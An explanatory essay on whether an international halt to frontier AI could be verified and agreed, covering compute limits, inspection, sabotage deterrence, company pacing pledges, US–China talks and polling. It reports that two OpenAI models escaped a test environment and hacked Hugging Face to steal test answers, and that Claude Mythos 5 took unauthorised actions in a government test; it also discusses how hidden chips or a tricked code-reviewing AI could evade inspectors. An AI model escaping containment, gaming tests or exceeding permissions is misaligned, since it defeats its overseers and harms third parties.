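Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed at the usual 16-bit precision. The chip would take about 79 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how the time falls as the cluster grows. The last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find a cluster of that size.

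| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power for the chips alone | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 11 kilowatts | Difficult |
| 100 | 9½ months | 70 kilowatts | Starting to become difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 70 megawatts | Easy |

The owner of 16 unregistered chips would therefore have to run them nonstop for five years to break the limit on training. The drafters estimate two years, because they assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format and run at half their rated speed. Anyone who wanted to break the limit sooner would need a bigger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

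Better algorithms weaken this protection over time. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take one twenty-seventh as many, and 16 chips could train it in 67 days. To keep the training time at five years, governments would have to lower the limit to less than one chip. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

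A developer could also spread a run over many sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips contain 1,008 chips, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025. If the chips worked together perfectly, they would finish the run in 29 days, though ordinary internet connections would slow them down. The draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover that the chips were connected. For this reason, the draft would ban research into training methods that tolerate slow connections.

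Undeclared chips are a more immediate problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If 1 per cent of those were in a hidden datacentre and matched the chip in the example, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. That would break the agreement but not produce a system near the frontier. A run a hundred times larger would take 21 months, which gives other countries some time to find the site. After three more years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, though, the same chips could achieve the same result as that larger run in 24 days.

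So a limit on chips mostly buys time, and how much it buys depends on whether governments can also slow research.

### Why research is harder to watch

Many algorithmic discoveries need very little hardware. Scher cites a finding by Peter Barnett, a MIRI colleague, that about half the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft agreement lets people own twice that much without registering it, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

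Two things help the inspectors. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need more chips. Few people also have the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the 27-fold gain that now takes three years would take at least thirty. But a tenth of the researchers would probably make more than a tenth of the progress, because they could drop the least promising work first.

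Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating harder. He has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also interview researchers, search their computers, or run sting operations that offer them illegal work. He also includes lie detectors, but concedes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

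Companies with the expertise to build frontier AI would face closer supervision. To protect trade secrets, an AI system could read all their code and alert human inspectors only when it found a likely violation. Auditors could work full time in the companies' offices, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Inspectors could also check training runs on registered clusters for unfamiliar methods, so a team that made a secret discovery on a few hidden chips would find it hard to use on a large cluster.

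Some of these measures would be cheap and quick to set up, especially whistleblower channels and interviews. Monitoring what chips are doing requires much more development, and inspectors would need to know that nobody had tricked the AI reviewing the code. The political problems could be worse than the technical ones. Scher acknowledges that a government with the power to read researchers' files and approve their papers could use it to suppress legitimate science or persecute opponents.

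Scher considers secret datacentres the hardest problem, and automated research makes it worse. The West learned the full extent of the Soviet bioweapons programme from a defector, and a covert AI project staffed by humans could be exposed the same way. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, such a project would still need chips but hardly any people who might reveal it. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. The 2025 draft agreement concentrates on training because it judged that the AI systems of that August could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use existing models as well as whether they train new ones. He remains uncertain how easily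 countries could verify limits on research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think states could restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might hack its datacentres. As Delaney describes the proposal in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they might also physically attack the computing and energy infrastructure. Since every state expects this response, none should think racing worthwhile.

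The two-power example shows how this could work. At p = 0.1, building alone is worth 9 and a joint halt is worth 6. Suppose the rival has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the project, which would leave the builder with a payoff of 1. Building alone is now worth 5.8, less than a joint halt, so neither power gains by cheating. This leaves out the damage from any war that follows.

Nuclear deterrence relies on punishing a visible attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before the dangerous event, using whatever it knows about a rival's computers. Satellites can find a large datacentre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. An algorithm that made training ten times cheaper might leave no visible sign. States that feared sabotage would also have good reason to hide their datacentres or put them underground.

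It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A state might act when a rival starts a very large training run, when AI takes over most of the rival's research, or when the rival's lead reaches six months. If it acts too early, it is attacking ordinary commerce, and if it waits too long, it may no longer be able to stop the project. Two states with different ideas about the trigger could end up in a conflict that neither intended.

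The worst danger is escalation, because the most likely targets are in countries with nuclear weapons. If the chance of a mistaken attack were 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over thirty years would be about 45 per cent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

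MIRI's draft would reduce the first two problems, because states could inspect registered chips and would have agreed on a numerical limit. But the draft also ultimately relies on force, so the danger of escalation remains. MAIM also isn't a halt, because every major power could keep developing AI as long as none seemed about to pull decisively ahead.

### What could be built, and how soon

Scher and colleagues admit there is no political will for their full agreement and sketch a slower route to it. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and sharing some information. They would then make annual confidential disclosures about their most dangerous systems and warn each other before large training runs. Limits and inspections would come later, after the two countries had tested them together. The early steps seem achievable because they resemble existing arms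 control and require neither side to stop anything, but they would not slow AI development by themselves.

An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is cautiously optimistic about verification, but it identifies two problems that better technology won't entirely solve. Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see military or commercial secrets. And even if a country shows inspectors every datacentre it has declared, it can't easily prove that it has no others.

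The most detailed alternative to MIRI's draft is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which describes a hypothetical US–China deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. It would make all AI research public and let companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's computing power. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips. That would leave 15,000 of every million untracked, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days at the speed in the example. Publishing research would make it easier to see what companies were doing, but it would also give anyone with hidden chips the best algorithms, which MIRI's researchers would rather keep secret.

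Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead or who inspects military sites. Letting Chinese companies catch up would make the deal attractive to Beijing and probably unacceptable to Washington. This is a strong objection to Plan A in particular. A flat ban like MIRI's has a similar problem, because the United States would be giving up its current lead.

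RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government, recommends keeping several options open. Its 2026 strategy paper calls this "Freedom of Action", according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). The paper compares seven strategies, including outright acceleration, joint development with China, and a verifiable global moratorium. Under another, the United States would halt its own frontier work and, if necessary, destroy foreign projects. This is closer than MAIM to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. The best choice depends on unknowns such as how near the danger is and whether countries can cooperate on restraint, so RAND wants the government to start funding verification technology, better information about the frontier, and emergency plans now. Clark thinks current American policy mostly amounts to acceleration.

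Other advice is similar. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, recommends making the country resilient rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Such advice is sensible when so much is uncertain, but a halt gets harder to verify the longer governments wait.

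Engineers have started building verification tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system, which records traffic between chips and reruns some of the computation to check what the operator declared. Amodo has a commercial interest in this work. Another startup, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team that tries to defeat verification methods on real servers and publishes its results, including the failures.

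The summary of Plan A estimates that these tools would take one to two years to finish. Scher and colleagues, relying on earlier work by other researchers, expect secure on-chip monitoring to take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months. Adding secure monitoring to existing chips could take another year or two. If Christiano is right that superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, the tools could come too late under either estimate.

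Governments wouldn't have to wait for these tools if they accepted a cruder halt. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacentres down, with inspectors and satellites to check, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a December 2026 review of the field by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. It is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a datacentre is switched off than to tell what its chips are computing. But a shutdown would take away the AI services that people already use, which most advocates of a halt want to keep.

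## Are companies, governments and the public willing to stop?

Switching off datacentres takes less technology than monitoring them but far more political will. By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to a halt, nor had any leading AI company. Several company heads had said they wanted to slow down, and two companies had briefly stopped some of their training.

### What the companies say they want

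On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report on how much of its AI development was already being done by AI. The company thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but asked only for "the option to slow or temporarily pause". Several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, under rules that everyone could verify. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), overstated Anthropic's request.

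That summer two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the alarm this caused inside the companies. On 28 July their employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Eventually 1,386 people signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours.

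The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some signatories want more than the letter requests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, warned that the idea works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. The number of signatures therefore shows wide support for having the ability to slow down, but very little about who would use it.

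Amodei went further on 12 September, in the first of his two essays on pacing. He argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities, but added that "pacing does not mean halting". In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models by studying the weak ones of the time. He compared this to learning human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a swarm of AI agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

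His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also publicly supported the ability to slow down, as his colleague Stephanie Chan noted when she signed the July letter.

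Amodei does not want democracies to lose their lead over China, so they can slow down by no more than the length of that lead. But he also writes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and a lead of some months is shorter than that. Tighter controls on chip exports, which Anthropic also wants, might lengthen the lead. Otherwise, a slowdown of a year or two would require China to slow down too.

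A ceiling of this kind also requires someone to measure the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Two governments could look at the same models and disagree by months about how much time was left.

Other critics distrust Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is likely to lead to bad outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in his own company. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would certainly benefit the leader. That is a reason to have outsiders set and check the limits, which Amodei's plan partly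 does, but it doesn't show that his warning is false.

### Why not just slow down?

Amodei asked the government to exempt safety talks between competitors from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rival firms. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump and formerly his "AI czar", replied that companies worried about their products should slow down on their own. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview, Sacks thought the companies were bargaining over something they already owed the public. He opposed an industry-wide slowdown but was open to independent audits and some transparency rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely mainly on companies' legal liability for harm.

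Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing its own work. Altman more or less conceded the point when he said that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote when signing the July letter that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

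But Sacks's answer doesn't solve the coordination problem. Companies could solve it by agreeing to slow down together, but antitrust law makes such agreements risky. Liability doesn't solve it either, because it can only deter a company from causing damage that a court could make it pay for, and no court would exist after human extinction.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Both companies installed systems that can automatically stop a model's work when it behaves suspiciously, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Google DeepMind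 had not announced a pause by then. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

OpenAI also gave up a product launch. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The commercial sacrifice was real but short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon nine days later. That was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026).

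A company can also hold back a release without slowing development. The more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research system that OpenAI says it never meant to release. A company could delay every product for safety reasons while its researchers used stronger models to build the next ones, which is what most worries the people calling for restraint.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed a pretraining run, the first and usually largest stage of making a model, by six weeks while its other research continued.

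Lifland estimates that if companies applied the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. The longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay. These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty. Even the longest of these delays is shorter than the year or two that developers may need to finish the tools for verifying an international deal.

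However, companies have a financial incentive to keep building. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

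### The United States and Britain

In 2023 the US government ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, but neither government tried to stop development. Trump revoked the US order on returning to office in January 2025.

Trump responded to Amodei's essay by calling fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart, (High IQ) President", and that restrictions on American companies would help China, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. Sacks was milder, telling CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

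Yet Trump's administration had already held back AI models that summer. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In June Trump had signed an order giving officials 30 days to review the most powerful models before release. These measures concerned who could use finished models and left companies free to train new ones. But they show that Washington can act against a leading developer within weeks when it sees a security threat, even without a new law.

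On 29 September, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord mentions possible future laws but leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei described it as "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility.

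The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The American government now uses the term both for chatbots already on sale and for the far more capable systems that campaigners want to ban. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence will therefore have to define it more carefully.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants such a ban. According to TechSpot, his September bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, and developers could face 20 years in prison. To become law, the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override his veto.

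Britain has concentrated on testing. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute ran the test in which Mythos 5 misbehaved, so its work can expose dangers that might justify a halt. But the government did not set it up to license or forbid training. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. By then more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for such rules.

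### China

Chinese officials have sent mixed signals. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry dismissed fears of an existential crisis, much as Trump had. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

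The essay does not call for slowing down. It may be a sign that people close to the leadership now think catastrophe is more likely than they did before, which would make a deal easier. But a government can fear a technology and still want to control it before anyone else does, as Aschenbrenner predicted.

Chinese policy encourages the use of AI throughout the economy. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan says that President Xi Jinping sees AI mainly as a way to improve other industries, and that China's biggest recent policy, "AI+", applies it to manufacturing and scientific research. On 3 November the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system, but such rules are compatible with rapid development.

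China's AI companies seem more interested in AGI than its government does. A leaked transcript from a May 2026 meeting shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says many Chinese researchers expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. That expectation gives them less reason to want an emergency brake. But some prominent Chinese scientists do want one. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

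Sheehan thinks the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but doubts that superintelligence would let one of them permanently dominate the other. If it would not, building alone would be worth less in the two-power example. Suppose it is worth 6.5 instead of 10 if no catastrophe follows. Even with only a 0.1 chance of catastrophe, the lone builder can expect 5.85, less than the 6 that each side gets from a joint halt. Neither would gain by cheating, though each would still need to trust the other to stop. American officials who describe AI as a contest that one country will win for good therefore make restraint harder to agree on, whether or not they are right.

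### Talks between governments

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some likened to the Cold War "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

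The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged the two countries to discuss moderating the speed of AI development at their September talks. The published results mention no such limit. An incident channel, however, resembles the first and easiest stage of MIRI's gradual route to a halt, in which states share information before they restrict anything.

Amodei thinks the easiest next step would be to ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release, perhaps under a global standards body, would be harder, and a shared speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. A halt would presumably be harder than any of these.

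When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent also said American companies must keep their technological lead, and that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week. The "minimum guardrails" that diplomats spoke of that month remained undefined. So far the two governments have agreed on rules for using AI and managing accidents, but not on any limits to how capable it becomes.

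At the United Nations in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. This is narrower than a halt, since a company could respect such limits and keep building more capable models. Even so, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that week that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

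### What the public wants

Polls usually find that Americans care more about making AI safe than about developing it quickly. In April and May 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. But about four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so well over half must have held both views. That is roughly Amodei's position and far from Yudkowsky's.

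The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is "proven safe and controllable", or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who would never accept it, so it doesn't show how many want a permanent ban.

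Two polls from the spring of 2023 show how much a question's wording affects support for a pause. YouGov told more than 20,000 US adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent supported it and 13 per cent opposed it. The research group Rethink Priorities put the question more neutrally to about 2,400 people and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. Neither poll shows how many people would give up AI services they use every day, or would still want a pause if China kept developing AI.

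All these polls predate the rogue-agent attacks of 2026, which brought the subject to far more people. Voters have since put some pressure on politicians, mainly over datacentres. Vivek Ramaswamy and Mike Rogers, Republican candidates in Ohio and Michigan and strong supporters of Trump, broke with him before the November elections by backing efforts to suspend datacentre construction in their states. A state moratorium could slow the growth of American computing power, but it would not stop anyone from training models in existing datacentres. Some people protesting against new datacentres are worried about their electricity bills and may have no opinion on superintelligence.
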